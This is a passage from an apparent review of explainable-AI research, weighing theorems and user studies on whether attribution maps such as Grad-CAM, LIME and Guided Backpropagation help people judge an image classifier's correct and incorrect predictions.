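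The theorem requires that plausibility be statistically independent of correctness. Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that plausibility is "unconditioned" on correctness because its definition does not mention correctness, but the two can still be correlated. If a model tends to make mistakes when it relies on the background, a faithful method will give less plausible maps for those mistakes, and a user who rejects advice with odd-looking maps will reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

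The theorem also does not account for people's knowledge of their own ability. Suppose the person in the example often knows when they are unsure, and accepts 90% of the advice when their own answer would have been wrong but only 50% when it would have been right. Since the errors are independent, they accept 62% of the advice whether it is correct or not. The team is then right in 0.62 × 80% + 0.70 × 50% = 84.6% of cases, more than either member alone. The upper limit therefore applies only if acceptance is also unrelated to the accuracy of the person's own answer. The researchers acknowledge in the earlier version of the paper that their model of teamwork is the simplest possible and that real users may weigh the AI's opinion against their own.

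The simulations used to check both theorems ran 1,000 trials of 2,000 cases each. When plausibility was unrelated to correctness, no simulated team beat its better member. The simulated people followed the rules assumed in the theorems, so the results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about real users.

The second theorem suggests a better use for plausibility scores. Jin, Li and Hamarneh recommend measuring whether a method's maps are more plausible for correct predictions than for wrong ones. But a good result would not prove that the maps explain the model's predictions, because a method could trace the object clearly when the model is confident and blur it when the model is not. Such maps would lead users to accept better advice, but a single number for the model's confidence would help them in the same way.

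### What users could do with different maps

Kares and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, Guided Backpropagation draws outlines, and LIME cuts out separate sections of the image. The participants estimated how accurate an image classifier was on different classes and judged which pictures it would classify correctly. They also rated how satisfied they were with the maps and how much they trusted the maps and the classifier.

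The researchers also scored the maps with mathematical measures of faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, complexity and localization. The three kinds of evaluation disagreed:

- Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods.
- Participants with Grad-CAM maps did best at judging the classifier.
- Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores.

Before collecting data, the team predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best with users. The experiment could have missed small differences in trust, since it was designed to detect small to medium effects and fell slightly short of the planned 174 participants. It also had no group without maps, so it shows that Grad-CAM helped more than the other two methods but not that it helped more than having no map.

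Earlier studies have given mixed results. Colin and colleagues (2022), whose work Kares and colleagues summarize, measured a method's usefulness by how well people could predict a classifier's output after seeing the method's maps. Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for only one of three classifiers. A map's usefulness therefore depends on the model and the task as well as the method, which a single plausibility score for a method cannot capture.

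*HIVE* (Kim and colleagues, 2022) is a framework for testing whether visual explanations help people make decisions. With Grad-CAM, participants identified the classifier's predictions more often than chance. More broadly, however, the study found that explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions, and that people could not reliably use the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In the terms of the second theorem, *r* and *w* were too close together. This is better evidence for Jin, Li and Hamarneh's worry than their own correlation, because it involves real users judging predictions.

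### Preference and performance

The maps people prefer are not always the ones that help them most. Kares and colleagues describe a study by Khadivpour and colleagues in which participants preferred Grad-CAM to LIME but predicted the classifier's behaviour about equally well with both. With only 20 participants making five predictions in each condition, the study could have detected only a large difference. In a game used by Morrison and colleagues, people did better with Grad-CAM than with LIME.

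In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) studied how preference relates to performance, using two online experiments and a study in which participants thought aloud. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with the AI's help. This is a reason to doubt that ratings of attribution maps can replace tests of performance, although the experiments were not about such maps.

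They also found that how well people could predict the AI's output did not indicate how well they made decisions with it. This is a problem for most of the studies above. Kares and colleagues and Colin and colleagues tested whether people could anticipate a classifier's behaviour. That is a reasonable measure of understanding, but a doctor who can predict an AI's output may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

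### Whether any of the criteria predicted performance

Kares and colleagues cite two studies, one of them *HIVE*, in which localization scores did not indicate how well people could use different maps to judge whether predictions were correct. They had expected the scores to correlate strongly with human evaluations, because people also classify pictures by finding the object. People expect a map to highlight the object whether the prediction is right or wrong, so a map that does may give them little reason to reject a mistake.

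In the study by Colin and colleagues, faithfulness scores were not associated with the maps' usefulness either. Faithfulness may still matter, since the scores may measure it poorly. A faithful map can also fail to help because it is too hard to read or shows something irrelevant to the user's task.

There is little evidence that sparser maps help people. Dinu and colleagues found that the number of features shown had no detectable effect on which model people chose. Kares and colleagues included complexity among their measures and found that some were associated with participants' understanding, but often in the opposite direction from what they expected.

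Spatial coherence has slightly better support. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth regions, had the best performance in two of the comparisons above. The clean gradient maps in *Sparks of Explainability* were also more useful to people than the speckled ones. But smoothness may not explain these results, because Grad-CAM also computes its scores differently from the other methods, and the two gradient experiments used different classifiers.

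An experiment could isolate the effect of the maps' appearance by showing some people the same maps at several levels of blur and others no maps. If people became better at spotting the model's mistakes as the blur increased, the improvement would have to come from how the maps look.
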